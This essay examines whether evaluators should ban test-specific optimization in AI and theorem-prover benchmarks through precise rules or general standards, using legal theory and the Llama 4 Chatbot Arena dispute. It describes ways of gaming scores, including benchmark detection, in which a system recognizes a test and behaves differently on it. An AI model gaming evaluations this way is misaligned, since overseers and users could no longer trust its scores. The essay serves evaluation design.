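# Precise Rules or General Standards for Banning Test-Specific Optimization in AI Evaluations

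## What rules, standards and test-specific optimization are

A benchmark is a set of test problems that researchers and companies use to measure and compare computer systems, including AI systems. The evaluator sets the test, writes its rules and publishes the scores. The entrant, who submits a system for scoring, may be a person, a team, a company or an AI agent acting for one of these. Because high scores bring prizes and reputation, entrants look for ways to raise them, and some of these methods don't make the system more useful outside the test. Evaluators therefore ban certain methods, either precisely ("no more than two submissions a week") or in general terms that somebody must interpret later ("techniques must be general purpose"). Legislators face the same choice when they draft laws. Legal scholars, who have studied this choice for decades, call the precise form a rule and the general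 form a standard.

### Scores and generalization

A theorem prover is a program that takes axioms and a conjecture and searches for a proof of the conjecture. Suppose an evaluator scores provers on 200 problems that anyone can download. One entrant works out all 200 proofs beforehand and stores them in a table inside the prover. The prover then scores 200 out of 200 by looking up each problem and printing the stored proof. It runs an ordinary search only if a problem isn't in the table.

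Problem 201 is not in the table, so the prover has to solve it by search, which played no part in the score. A prover with this table would have scored 200 whether its search solves nine in ten new problems or none. Nobody can therefore use the score to tell such provers apart, or to predict what any of them will do with problem 201.

*Generalization*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a human version of this prover. One student, Ellie, prepares for an exam by memorizing the answers to past exams. Another, Irene, has a poor memory but picks up patterns and gets 90 per cent right. Ellie gets a perfect mark and beats Irene if the exam reuses old questions. But if the questions are new, Ellie's memorized answers don't help her, while Irene may well still get 90 per cent.

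Generalization is how well performance on the test carries over to new problems of the same kind. The generalization gap puts a number on the shortfall:

gap = score on the known test − score on new problems of the same kind and difficulty

If the prover's search, without the table, solves 60 of the 200 known problems (30 per cent) and 30 per cent of new ones, the gap is zero. Adding the table raises the known score to 100 per cent but leaves the new score at 30 per cent, so the gap becomes 70 points. The condition about difficulty matters because a prover that has memorized nothing will also score lower on new problems if they are harder. Evaluators can only estimate the new score because, as Dive into Deep Learning explains, it is an average over an endless supply of fresh examples. The estimate has to come from a sample that was not used to build the system.

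The particular problems in a test do not matter in themselves. A lecture published by mlfoundations (2021) makes this point about ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs: its 100,000 test images are not special, and a classifier that scores 83 per cent on them should score about 82 to 84 per cent on new images from the same source.

"New problems of the same kind" can mean two things. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard* (2025) describes the traditional arrangement, in which the test items come from the same distribution as the developers' training examples, and many will closely resemble those examples. In the stricter arrangement, no test item may be too similar to any training example. The paper argues that the stricter one is closer to what people expect of generative AI, which is to cope with something wholly new. The choice matters for a prover that stores 200 proofs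 and also recognizes the same problems with the symbols renamed. It will appear to generalize if the new problems include renamed copies, and will fail if the evaluator has excluded them.

Test-specific optimization is work that raises the score on a particular test by more than it improves performance on the tasks the test represents. The stored table is the extreme case because it improves only the test score. It is also a crude form of benchmark detection, in which a system recognizes that it is being tested, or which test it is taking, and behaves differently as a result.

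Most cases are mixed. The CADE ATP System Competition (CASC), the annual world championship for automatic theorem provers, draws its problems from a public library, Thousands of Problems for Theorem Provers (TPTP). *Proceedings of the 13th IJCAR ATP System Competition (CASC-J13)* (Sutcliffe, 2026) describes the 23 systems in the July 2026 contest, including a prover named E. E's developer tested about 1,615 search strategies on various versions of the library and kept 420. E sorts each incoming problem into a class by simple features, such as the number of clauses and whether it involves equality, and then runs a schedule of strategies for that class. The first strategy in a schedule is the one that solved the most library problems of that class in the first slice of time. Each later strategy was added because it solved problems that the earlier ones had not.

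The developer describes no table of proofs, but the contents of the library shaped every schedule. Some of this tuning also helps with new problems that resemble the old ones, while tuning that fits a quirk of the library helps only there. Inspecting the program will not reveal how much of the tuning is of each kind. Machine learning researchers call the second kind overfitting, and it can happen without any intent to deceive. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reports the worry that whole research communities drift into it over the years by building models that exploit accidental features of the data.

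### When a ban gets its content

An evaluator who wants to forbid the stored table can write the ban as a rule or a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis of how to write laws, distinguishes the two by whether their content is set before or after people act. In a contest, a rule (or bright-line rule) is a prohibition whose content the evaluator fixes before anyone acts, so applying it needs little judgment. A standard is a prohibition in general terms. An adjudicator, meaning the person, panel or program that decides whether an entry broke the ban, settles what the standard means in a given case after the act.

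Speed limits are the usual illustration of the difference between rules and standards. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, explains that under a limit of 65 miles per hour, a driver who goes faster has broken the law, a driver at 65 or below has not, and no other circumstance is relevant. Under a law that says "no faster than is reasonable", somebody must look into the driving conditions and decide what was reasonable, and the driver had to guess at that decision while driving. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, describes the same contrast for the police. An officer enforcing a 55-mile-per-hour limit determines how fast a car was going, but not what speed is unlawful or which speeders deserve to be let off. An officer told to "ensure safe driving" has a say in those decisions too.

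How finely a law distinguishes between cases is a separate question from whether it does so in advance, as a rule does, or afterwards, as a standard does. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, warns against assuming that rules are simple and standards are subtle. People who assume that standards are more finely tailored are picturing an adjudicator with unlimited time who weighs every relevant fact. In practice, nobody commissions a series of expert studies for an ordinary negligence case over a modest sum. A tax code, which is mostly rules, draws far more distinctions than a jury would if a court asked it how much tax somebody ought to pay.

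A rule can run to hundreds of pages or be as short as "No more than two submissions a week". A standard can be as short as CASC's catch-all provision, "No cheating is allowed", though courts sometimes write long ones. Korobkin's example is a California decision on contract clauses that excuse a business from liability for its own negligence. The court named six characteristics that bear on whether such a clause offends public policy, but in most cases nobody can predict the outcome from the list.

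A ban can be a rule and still be hard to enforce. For part of an earlier contest, CASC-J8, the organizers took problems from public collections. According to TPTP's *The CADE ATP System Competition*, they expected entrants to "honestly" refrain from tuning on those problems beforehand. Entrants knew in advance what they must not do, so by Kaplow's criterion this ban is close to a rule. But an outsider would have had great trouble finding out whether they had complied.

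### How a ban can miss its purpose

The wording of a ban may not match its purpose. Schauer's example is the minimum driving age of sixteen, which is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but some fifteen-year-olds would drive responsibly and some adults do not. A ban is overinclusive when it covers harmless conduct and underinclusive when it misses harmful conduct. A restaurant's "No dogs allowed" sign is both, since it bars a well-behaved guide dog but not bears or pigs.

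A decision-maker can avoid a rule's wrong results by applying its purpose instead of its wording. But Schauer points out that if the wording is followed only when it gives the same result as the purpose, it is no more than a rule of thumb. Having a rule means following it in some cases where it gives the wrong result.

CASC has had to deal with both overinclusive and underinclusive rules. For the 2004 contest, TPTP worded the ban on stored information to cover anything "specifically about TPTP problems". Taken literally, that was overinclusive, because it would cover a note of how long a typical library problem takes to solve, which a developer might use to set sensible time slices for any problem. The 2026 ban covers individual problems and their solutions, which is narrower but underinclusive, because a developer can fit a prover closely to the library as a whole without storing anything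 about any one problem. The organizers treat this as a real possibility, and Sutcliffe favours problems that are new to the library, until they make up half of each category or run out, to combat "excessive tuning" towards the previous version.

People can exploit an underinclusive ban through creative compliance, which means keeping to the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. The term comes from the study of tax and company law. *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001) distinguishes it from plain non-compliance. Somebody who carries undeclared cash out of the country in a suitcase is breaking the law and has to hide it, whereas a creative complier is prepared to argue that the arrangement is legal. In one of McBarnet's cases, British financial firms paid part of their staff's salaries in shares because shares did not attract national insurance contributions.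 When the government extended the charge to any commodity traded on a recognised exchange, the firms switched to fine wine, which was not traded on any such exchange but was easy to turn into cash.

Similarly, an entrant in the theorem-proving contest who may not store proofs could store, for each of the 200 problems, the search settings that let the prover find a proof in a second. The program would contain no proofs, but its score would be just as uninformative as if it did. CASC forbids this too. Entrants can also defeat the purpose of a contest without touching the test problems, for instance by putting a thin wrapper around somebody else's prover and submitting it as their own. Such an entry could be sound and fully automatic, as the contest requires, but add nothing to a comparison of provers. Sutcliffe discourages these entries and reserves the power to disallow them or move them to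 a division without rankings.

Precise rules can permit practices as well as forbid them. A safe harbour is a precisely described practice that the evaluator declares allowed in advance. According to TPTP's *The CADE ATP System Competition*, the organizers of one CASC-24 division supplied training problems with solutions, and systems could tune themselves on these during the contest. Entrants did not have to guess how a panel would judge this tuning.

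### The scale between the two forms

Few real bans are purely rules or purely standards. Korobkin places the two at the ends of a spectrum and describes how a law can move along it. If courts occasionally excuse a driver who was speeding to get a sick friend to hospital, the 65-mile limit is still a rule, though a slightly less pure one. If they excuse drivers often and unpredictably, people can rely less on the posted number, and eventually the limit works as a standard even though it is still worded as a rule. Precedent can move a standard toward a rule. For example, if landlords must provide "habitable" apartments, a court may decide that an apartment without heat is not habitable. Once later courts treat that decision as binding, the law has a rule about heat, while the general standard still governs other problems such as leaks and insects.

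On Kaplow's account, a law is more like a rule the more people can know beforehand about how it will be applied, regardless of its wording. A law might forbid the release of "hazardous substances" and let adjudicators decide which substances count. If everyone knows that the adjudicators will follow a recent government study, the law works almost like a rule with the study written into it. By the same reasoning, an evaluator who publishes past rulings on what counts as "general purpose", and sticks to them, makes that phrase more like a rule without editing it.

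CASC's provisions vary in how rule-like they are. The time limit is close to a pure rule, since a prover that overruns has not solved the problem. The ban on storing solutions is somewhat less rule-like, and the requirement to use general-purpose techniques is much closer to a standard, because a panel has to interpret it. Sutcliffe calls the rules "absolute" but in the next sentence allows the panel, and only the panel, to make exceptions. How rule-like the provisions are in practice therefore depends partly on how often the panel makes them.

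Legal scholars ask three questions about a ban, whether it is closer to a rule or a standard. The first is how people evade it. McBarnet expects creative compliance in any area of law where people have both the motive to resist and the money or know-how to do it legally. The second is what compliance costs and who pays. Kaplow starts from the observation that rules typically cost more to create and standards more to interpret and apply. The third is how much depends on the judge. In theory a standard never gives the wrong result, because the adjudicator can decide each case correctly. Korobkin gives reasons to doubt this will happen, since adjudicators make mistakes and economize on effort, and some have agendas of their own. They can also misapply a rule, but such errors tend to be more obvious and so easier to correct on appeal.

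## Deciding which conduct to ban

The evaluator has to say which conduct is wrong before choosing how to word a ban, because the conduct affects how people will evade the ban, what burdens it will impose and how much a judge will have to decide. Some ways of raising a score are indefensible, while others are hard to tell from good engineering. It also matters who could detect the conduct, because a ban on something only the entrant can see relies on the entrant's honesty.

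### From stored answers to repeated queries

Storing the answers is the clearest case, as with the prover that looked up its 200 proofs in a table. If entrants hand over readable source code, anyone who reads it can find the table. But users of a commercial AI model usually see only its replies, and a single reply looks the same whether the system stored it or worked it out.

Training on test items has much the same effect. A neural network learns by adjusting millions or billions of weights to fit examples. If the examples include the test questions and their answers, the network may reproduce them without a table for an inspector to find. This can happen by accident, since developers collect web text in bulk and published test questions are part of the web. An evaluator who bans training on test items has to decide whether the ban covers carelessness. Outsiders can rarely check whether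 it has happened, because few companies publish their training data. Readers had to take Meta's word in April 2025, when a rumour spread that it had trained its Llama 4 models to do well on benchmarks. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) recounts that Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, called the claim that the company had trained on test sets "simply not true".

In benchmark detection, a system recognizes test questions and treats them differently from other questions. A chatbot might spend ten times as long on questions formatted like a well-known exam as on others. It earns its score, but its users never get that performance. An outsider can reword the test questions and see whether the score drops, although memorized answers would also cause a drop. Recognizing a problem's type is not wrong in itself; the theorem prover E, for example, does so for every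 problem, whatever its source.

An entrant who cannot see the answers can still work them out from the scores. Suppose a test has 200 yes-or-no questions and the evaluator's server reports only the total score. The entrant changes one answer, resubmits and sees whether the total went up or down, which reveals the right answer to that question. About 200 submissions reveal the whole answer key. A developer who tries many small changes and keeps the ones that raise the score is also extracting information about the answers, but more slowly. This is why evaluators limit submissions, and why it mattered when a team from the Chinese company Baidu exceeded such a limit in 2015. The evaluator can count each account's submissions in the server's log, which the public cannot see, but an entrant can evade that count by opening a second account.

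### Publishing the best of many variants

An entrant can also benefit from luck, without learning anything about the questions, by submitting several variants of a system, viewing the scores in private and publishing only the highest. Every score depends partly on luck, and the variant with the highest score was probably luckier than average.

Suppose 27 variants are equally good, and chance alone spreads their scores around the true value with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the scores are independent and follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the highest of 27 lies on average 2.00 standard deviations above the mean:

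expected excess of the best = 2.00 × 10 = 20 points

The multiplier is 0.56 for two variants, 0.85 for three, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty. Most of the advantage of fifty variants therefore comes from the first ten, and an entrant limited to ten could still expect to gain about 15 points.

Real variants also differ in quality, and helping a developer pick the better one is a proper use of a test. If true quality also has a standard deviation of 10 points, observed scores have a standard deviation of about 14, and the highest of 27 scores should be about 28 points above average. Half of that lead comes from real quality and the rest from luck. An outsider who sees only the one published score can't separate the two, or know that 26 other variants were tested.

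### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

In 2025 a dispute over this practice and a related one broke out at Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a question, receive answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better answer. The operator, LMArena (now called Arena), converts the votes into a score for each model. A 20-point lead means winning roughly 53 votes in 100, a small edge that can make a difference of several places in the ranking.

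Meta released two Llama 4 models in early April 2025. One of them, Maverick, ranked second on the LMArena leaderboard with 1417 points, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Meta quoted the score in its press release. Researchers then found in the fine print that Meta had entered an "experimental chat version", which was "optimized for conversationality" and differed from the version it released to the public. A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants".

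LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests, with a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clearer that it had customized the model to please human voters. However, as The Verge's reporter noted, LMArena's rules did not explicitly forbid what Meta had done, so LMArena was holding Meta to an unwritten expectation.

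The published contests contained long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). When LMArena adjusted statistically for length and formatting, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth. LMArena later tested the public version, which ranked 32nd on April 12. The gap between the two versions' ranks can't be attributed entirely to style, because the versions may have differed in other ways and neighbouring models often had close scores.

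Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported how many unreleased models from each company appeared in random contests collected from the site between January and March, before the release. Meta had 27, all in March, and another 16 on the site's leaderboard for image understanding, for a total of 43. Google had 10. The study found none from academic laboratories. As the paper discloses, many of its authors work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the site.

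"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports its own test of the effect of multiple entries, because the researchers could not see Meta's private scores. Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied, correctly, that the 17-point difference between the identical copies was ordinary noise, since their error margins overlapped. The margins were about 20 points either way. If these are the usual 95 per cent intervals, each score has a standard deviation of about 10, and a difference of 17 between two such scores is unremarkable. But an entrant who submits many variants and keeps the best exploits this same noise.

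The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures for their simulation: a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage, and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the result depends entirely on the assumed spread, and that the simulation mixed real differences between variants with luck. Arena's own simulation, which started from real votes, gave a gain of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes. Dividing that gain by the multiplier for 50 variants gives a standard deviation of about 5 points, so testing 27 variants would give a gain of about 10. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so with 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena now accepts, the gain from 27 variants would be about 17 points. The bias is therefore real but modest,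 and far too small by itself to lift a model from 32nd place to second.

Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said that any provider could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that it had tested nine such models for Cohere in 2025.

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every variant's score permanently and to cap private variants, suggesting three at a time. Arena did neither. A mid-2025 version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* explicitly allows all providers to test multiple variants before release. Arena had first planned to mark a score as provisional if the provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel. On September 18, 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it introduced a broader "preliminary" tag for any model it had tested anonymously before release. The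 tag stays until enough fresh votes come in. Fresh votes correct for luck because they come after the choice of variant, but if Arena pools them with the old ones, they only dilute the bias. An 11-point bias in 3,000 votes would still be about 7 points after 2,000 more.

Arena dealt more firmly with model swapping, turning part of its unwritten expectation of 2025 into a rule. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated April 30, requires providers that launch a model on the site before its general release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they intend to release. Arena removes the model if it turns out to differ. The later *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* keeps this requirement and still permits multiple private variants.

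In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, which reports the interview, presents the remark as part of a wider attack on the company's AI work. The remark is consistent with Meta's own fine print, and it concerns the choice of model for each test, which is a different charge from training on test questions.

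### Tuning to the style of a test

As the emoticon example shows, a developer can study what a test rewards and shape a system to match without using any test items. Singh and colleagues measured how much this might raise scores. They gave a small language model further training in three versions, drawing 0, 30 or 70 per cent of the training examples from Arena contests. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, with another AI model as the judge. Against a Llama model of similar size, the three versions won 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 per cent of the time. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, they scored 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 per cent.

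The paper takes this as a sign of overfitting, but the evidence is weak. MMLU does not test conversation, so a flat score there doesn't show whether people elsewhere would also prefer the new answers. Arena objected, fairly, that a fixed set of prompts with no human voters is not Chatbot Arena. The experiment does show that a developer can double a score on this kind of test with the right training data and no special effort.

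This conduct is also hard to separate cleanly from training on test items. Cohere received prompts from the site in December 2024, and 7.3 per cent of them appeared again word for word in January. Anyone who trains on one month's prompts is therefore also training on some of the next month's test. The repeated share is 9 per cent if near-copies count, but a near-copy here is a prompt with a similarity above 0.95, as computed by a particular language model, and another evaluator could reasonably choose a different threshold.

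An outsider can see that a model writes long answers with emoticons, but will find it much harder to learn whether the developer chose that style for the test or for customers. On a test where ordinary users vote, the developer may not know either.

### Tuning search strategies for theorem provers

In automated theorem proving, people have tuned systems to a public set of problems for decades and published their methods. Vampire, a prover that has done well in the CASC competition, has about a hundred options that control how it searches for a proof. A strategy is a choice of setting for every option. Vampire, like the prover E, works through a schedule of strategies, each with its own time limit.

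Bártek, Chvalovský and Suda (2024), in *Regularization in Spider-Style Strategy Discovery and Schedule Construction*, acknowledge that some people frown on research like theirs as mere "tuning for competitions". They rebuilt the method of Spider, the tool that had long produced Vampire's schedules. The method picks a problem from the TPTP library that the strategies collected so far don't cover, tries random settings until one solves it, and adjusts those settings to solve it faster. It then runs the new strategy on all the other problems. After 20 days on 120 processor cores, they had 1,096 strategies, which together solved 6,796 of 7,866 problems.

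They calculated that one schedule could solve 6,789 of these problems in about the time CASC allows, and it solved 6,612 when they ran it. Its developers had tuned each strategy in the schedule to a particular library problem. A search for stored solutions would still find nothing, because the schedule contains no proofs and treats every problem alike. The paper concludes that CASC will be "mainly a competition in memorization" unless it has a substantial set of unseen problems every year.

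They also measured how much of the tuning carried over to new problems. They split the problems at random, built a schedule on 80 per cent and tested it on the other 20 per cent, and did this 50 times. For each split they left out any strategy they had originally found by working on one of the test problems. With about 32 seconds per problem, and scaled up to the full library, the basic schedule solved 5,986 problems when measured on those it was built on and 5,616 when measured on the others, a gap of 370 problems, or 4.7 percentage points.

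Vampire's default strategy solved only 4,264 problems with four times as much time. At least 78 per cent of the improvement over this baseline carried over to problems not used to build the schedule. Those problems came from the same library, so this is generalization in the looser sense, to new problems that may closely resemble the old ones.

The next step was to try to narrow the gap by regularization, which means making changes that tend to improve results on unseen problems even if they worsen results on the known ones. The basic method builds a schedule step by step, each time adding the slice of running time with the highest *n*/*t*, where *n* is the number of new problems the slice solves and *t* is its length. This favours short slices that solve a single problem. The most effective change was to use *n*<sup>1.7</sup>/*t* instead, which favours slices that solve several problems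 at once. The schedule then solved 81 fewer of the known problems and 88 more of the unseen ones.

Further tuning on the known problems helped little on unseen ones. With a limit of about two minutes per problem, the researchers computed the best possible schedule for the training problems, which took over 16 hours instead of less than a minute. It solved 45 more known problems than the basic method, but only 8.5 more unseen ones. An observer would see both developers choosing strategies by their results on the library, and could tell whose tuning was more general only by testing on problems that neither had used.

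Tuning to one set of problems can even be what users want. McKeown and Sutcliffe (2025), in *Dataset-Specific Strategies for the E Theorem Prover*, worked with E's automatic mode, which inspects each problem and picks a strategy for it. They recorded its picks for every problem in a dataset, without trying to solve any, and merged them into one strategy for the whole set. For most settings they took the commonest value. For the rules that decide which formula to work on next, they combined all the rules that E had picked and weighted them by use. The merged strategy beat the automatic mode on all three datasets:

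| Dataset | Automatic mode | Merged strategy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPTPTP2078 (steps towards one theorem in analysis) | 1,151 | 1,210 | 5% |
| VBT (proofs about a data structure) | 2,637 | 2,841 | 8% |
| SLH-29 (higher-order logic) | 3,396 | 3,743 | 10% |

Unlike Bártek and colleagues, McKeown and Sutcliffe did not set problems aside, but one of their variants came close to doing so. It handled the problems in order and, for each one, merged only the picks for that problem and the ones before it. This variant solved fewer problems than the full merge but beat the automatic mode on every dataset. McKeown and Sutcliffe see a use for it in interactive proof assistants, where a mathematician sends a prover one related problem after another. They expect less benefit on a very diverse collection.

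For that mathematician, a prover that adapts to the dataset is a better prover, but in a contest meant to rank provers for general use, the same merged strategy could be test-specific optimization. Both of the larger datasets have been used in CASC, which Sutcliffe runs. The evaluator first has to state which tasks the test represents, because whether the tuning is objectionable depends on them.

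### What an evaluator can describe exactly

For most of this conduct an evaluator can write an exact description, although each one leaves something out.

| Conduct | Exact description | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Storing answers | The entry contains no answer to a listed test item | Stored hints or settings that make an item easy |
| Training on test items | The training data contains no listed item | How close a paraphrase must be to count |
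| Benchmark detection | The program never checks for the test's name, address or items | Innocent-looking features that happen to pick out the test |
| Repeated queries | No more than a set number of submissions a week | Who counts as one entrant |
| Publishing the best of many | The evaluator publishes every variant's score | Selection on a private imitation of the test |
| Entering a version that users can't get | The tested and released systems are identical | Changes after release |

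Tuning to a test's general character does not fit in the table. It involves acts such as collecting examples, trying settings and keeping what works, which developers also do to improve a system honestly. Often nobody, including the developer, knows whether the tuning was test-specific until the system is run on new problems. A rule against choosing strategies by their results on TPTP would be exact, but it would also ban the schedule that lost 81 known problems and gained 88 unseen ones.

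## Comparing what the two forms cost

A precise rule takes work to write, even when the evaluator can describe the banned conduct exactly. For example, to set a weekly submission cap that keeps people from extracting the answers but doesn't hamper honest teams, the evaluator has to find out how often honest teams submit. A standard such as "do not use submissions to infer the answers" doesn't require this research, but each entrant has to guess how many submissions a panel would tolerate, and the panel has to investigate every suspicious account.

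### One-time costs and repeated costs

Kaplow built his economic analysis on this difference. Rules cost more to write than standards because drafters settle more questions in advance, and for the same reason they cost less to follow and enforce. In the earlier example of a law against releasing hazardous substances, the legislature needs studies of which substances are dangerous, and at what level, before it can publish a list of banned ones. If it bans "hazardous" releases without listing substances, it can skip the studies. But every firm with a doubtful chemical must then investigate it and predict what a court will decide, and the court has to investigate again.

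The legislature pays for the list once, but the list saves money every time somebody consults it. Rules therefore suit frequent conduct, while standards work best where conduct varies so much that any particular situation is rare. Kaplow contrasts the fluids that dry cleaners and garages regularly throw away with substances that hardly anyone uses. Without a rule for the common fluids, many small businesses would each have to pay for the same investigation. For the rare substances, a legislature could spend a lot on rules for situations that never arise.

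The relevant frequency is how often the conduct occurs, which can be very different from how often it is disputed. A clear rule may produce almost no disputes because people find it easy to obey. Negligence cases are common in court, but some involve situations so unusual that nobody would have thought to write a rule for them.

Kaplow credits several of these points to Ehrlich and Posner's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974) and to the law professor Colin Diver. Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983) loosely adapts Ehrlich and Posner's classification into four headings: how far people comply, how often the law catches the wrong cases, what the law costs to make, and what it costs to apply.

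Diver's main example is the retirement of airline pilots. A rule that nobody may fly a commercial aircraft after turning sixty is very easy to apply, but it grounds safe pilots. A ban on pilots who pose "an unreasonable risk of an accident" seems to match the purpose, but people will disagree about what it means. Tables that combine age, eyesight, blood pressure and flying hours might sort pilots accurately, but would be laborious to use. Diver observes that a more precise law may only exchange one kind of error for another. The age limit grounds a healthy pilot of 61 because the line is in the wrong place, and an examiner applying the vague version may ground the same pilot by misjudging the risk.

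Diver also expects committees to prefer vague wording, because agreement gets harder as committees grow larger and their members differ more. A contest committee drawn from rival laboratories may settle on "general purpose" because its members can't agree on anything narrower. Agencies with many cases, by contrast, tend to write precise rules. Of four federal agencies Diver had studied, the Mine Safety and Health Administration had the most cases and the clearest standard for setting penalties.

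### Entrants who don't find out

Entrants can avoid the cost of interpreting a ban by deciding what to do without interpreting it. Kaplow concludes that people who stand to gain little from an act will give it up rather than pay to learn how the law treats it, while those who stand to gain a lot will go ahead and risk the penalty. Only people in between will find out what the law says and act on it.

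An invented example shows how the form of the ban affects this choice. Suppose an entrant sees an even chance that a panel would forbid a certain tuning method. The method is worth *B* hours of work to the entrant, who keeps that benefit (publicity, for instance) even if the panel later imposes a penalty worth 100 hours. Finding out beforehand costs *I* hours. The expected gain from each choice is:

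give up the method: 0

go ahead without finding out: *B* − 50

find out, and use the method only if it is allowed: *B*/2 − *I*

If finding out whether the method is allowed takes 10 hours, as it might under a standard, doing so is the best choice only when *B* is between 20 and 80. If it takes one hour, as it might under a rule, the range widens to between 2 and 98. Under the standard, an entrant who values the method at 90 hours will therefore use it without checking, and one who values it at 15 hours will give it up even though it may well be allowed. Both would look up a rule and obey it. If finding out takes 25 hours or more, it isn't worthwhile for any entrant.

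A panel's careful reasoning about what "general purpose" means thus affects conduct only if entrants can predict it. The hours people spend on compliance are therefore also a poor guide to whether a ban works. Kaplow warns that high spending doesn't prove a law is too complicated, since many people may have good reason to learn its details, and that low spending may mean few people bother to read it.

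### Posner's legislature

Eric Posner, in *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, turns Kaplow's argument into a series of calculations for a legislature. (The Posner of the 1974 paper is Richard.) The legislature is considering an act, X, and knows only the probability that X is harmful. In the simplest case nobody looks up the law, whichever form it takes. The legislature then compares two amounts:

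the one-time cost of writing a rule

the cost of judging one accident × the expected number of accidents

If writing the rule would cost more, the legislature should enact a standard and leave the courts to decide the few cases that arise.

If people will take legal advice under either form, their legal bills also count against the standard. Posner finds it plausible that people will look up a rule but not a standard, because reading a code is easier than studying case law. In that case, the legislature must also count the accidents that better-informed people avoid as a benefit of the rule. In the most realistic case, some people look up nothing, some look up only rules and some look up both, so the answer depends on the size of each group and how much it gains from being informed.

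### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Writing a rule takes a contest's organizers 200 hours, and each entry then takes 1.1 hours, including the entrant's time to follow the rule and the organizers' time to enforce it. Writing a standard takes 20 hours, and each entry takes 7. For *n* entries, the totals in hours are:

rule = 200 + 1.1*n*

standard = 20 + 7*n*

The rule takes 180 more hours than the standard at the start but 5.9 fewer hours per entry, so the two take about the same total time at 31 entries (180 / 5.9 ≈ 30.5). With 20 entries, the standard takes 160 hours and the rule takes 222. With 2,000 entries, the standard takes 14,020 hours and the rule takes 2,400.

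The number of entries has to include every year the wording is in use. A contest that has 20 entries a year and keeps the same wording for two years would spend 244 hours on the rule or 300 on the standard. Many small annual contests, including CASC with its 23 systems in 2026, would pass 31 entries in the second year.

Rules need redrafting, however, because entrants find loopholes. Suppose each redraft takes the organizers 60 hours and adds half an hour per entry, since every entrant has to read the change and check an entry against it. With 2,000 entries, one redraft takes 1,060 hours, of which entrants spend 1,000. The rule still takes less total time than the standard after ten redrafts, but after the eleventh it takes 40 hours more. In the small annual contest, even if the organizers redraft the rule between every two editions, it becomes the less time-consuming form in the third year,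 at 406 hours against 440.

Kaplow would not count all of this against rules. Legislatures often revise tax codes, but the existing text guides people between revisions. A standard's meaning can change too, but without announcement, which makes it harder to predict. Kaplow makes an exception for tax evasion and other fraud, where precise wording can help people evade the law and some uncertainty may be useful.

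The last item is the harm from wrong decisions. A decision is wrong if it disqualifies a harmless entry or keeps in the ranking one that defeated the purpose of the ban. Wrongly kept entries include every one that uses a loophole before the organizers close it. Suppose each wrong decision does harm equal to 100 hours of work. If the rule gives the wrong result for 10 per cent of entries and the standard for 4 per cent, errors add 10 hours per entry to the rule and 4 to the standard. The rule then comes to 11.1 hours per entry and the standard to 11, so the standard has the lower total at any number of entries. If instead the rule is wrong for 4 per cent and the standard for 8 per cent, the rule has the lower total even for a contest with 20 entries.

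| Assumptions | 20 entries: rule | 20 entries: standard | 2,000 entries: rule | 2,000 entries: standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and applying only | 222 | 160 | 2,400 | 14,020 |
| With one redraft of the rule | 292 | 160 | 3,460 | 14,020 |
| With eleven redrafts | 992 | 160 | 14,060 | 14,020 |
| No redrafts; errors in 10% (rule) and 4% (standard) | 422 | 240 | 22,400 | 22,020 |
| No redrafts; errors in 4% (rule) and 8% (standard) | 302 | 320 | 10,400 | 30,020 |

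In this example, a difference of a few percentage points in the error rate can outweigh a hundredfold difference in the number of entries. For the larger contest, the standard becomes the better choice once the rule's error rate is about 5.8 points higher than the standard's. For the smaller one, the rule becomes the better choice once the standard's error rate is 3.1 points higher. These thresholds depend on how many hours a wrong decision wastes. If it wastes only 10, as it might in a contest with no prize and little publicity, the thresholds become ten times as large.

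Applying a standard may also take less effort over time if the panel publishes its rulings as precedents. But an arbitrary rule attracts requests for exceptions, and Diver warns that handling them can use up much of the effort the rule was supposed to save.

### Who pays

The totals combine the organizers' hours with the entrants'. Suppose that entrants spend 1 of the 1.1 hours per entry under the rule and 5 of the 7 under the standard. The organizers then spend 200 + 0.1*n* hours under the rule and 20 + 2*n* under the standard, which are equal at about 95 entries. For a contest with 60 entries, organizers who consider only their own time will choose the standard, because it takes them 140 hours instead of 206. But when the entrants' time is included, the rule takes 266 hours and the standard 440. Kaplow, citing Diver, raises the same concern about regulators, who may care more about their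 own costs than about those of the people they regulate.

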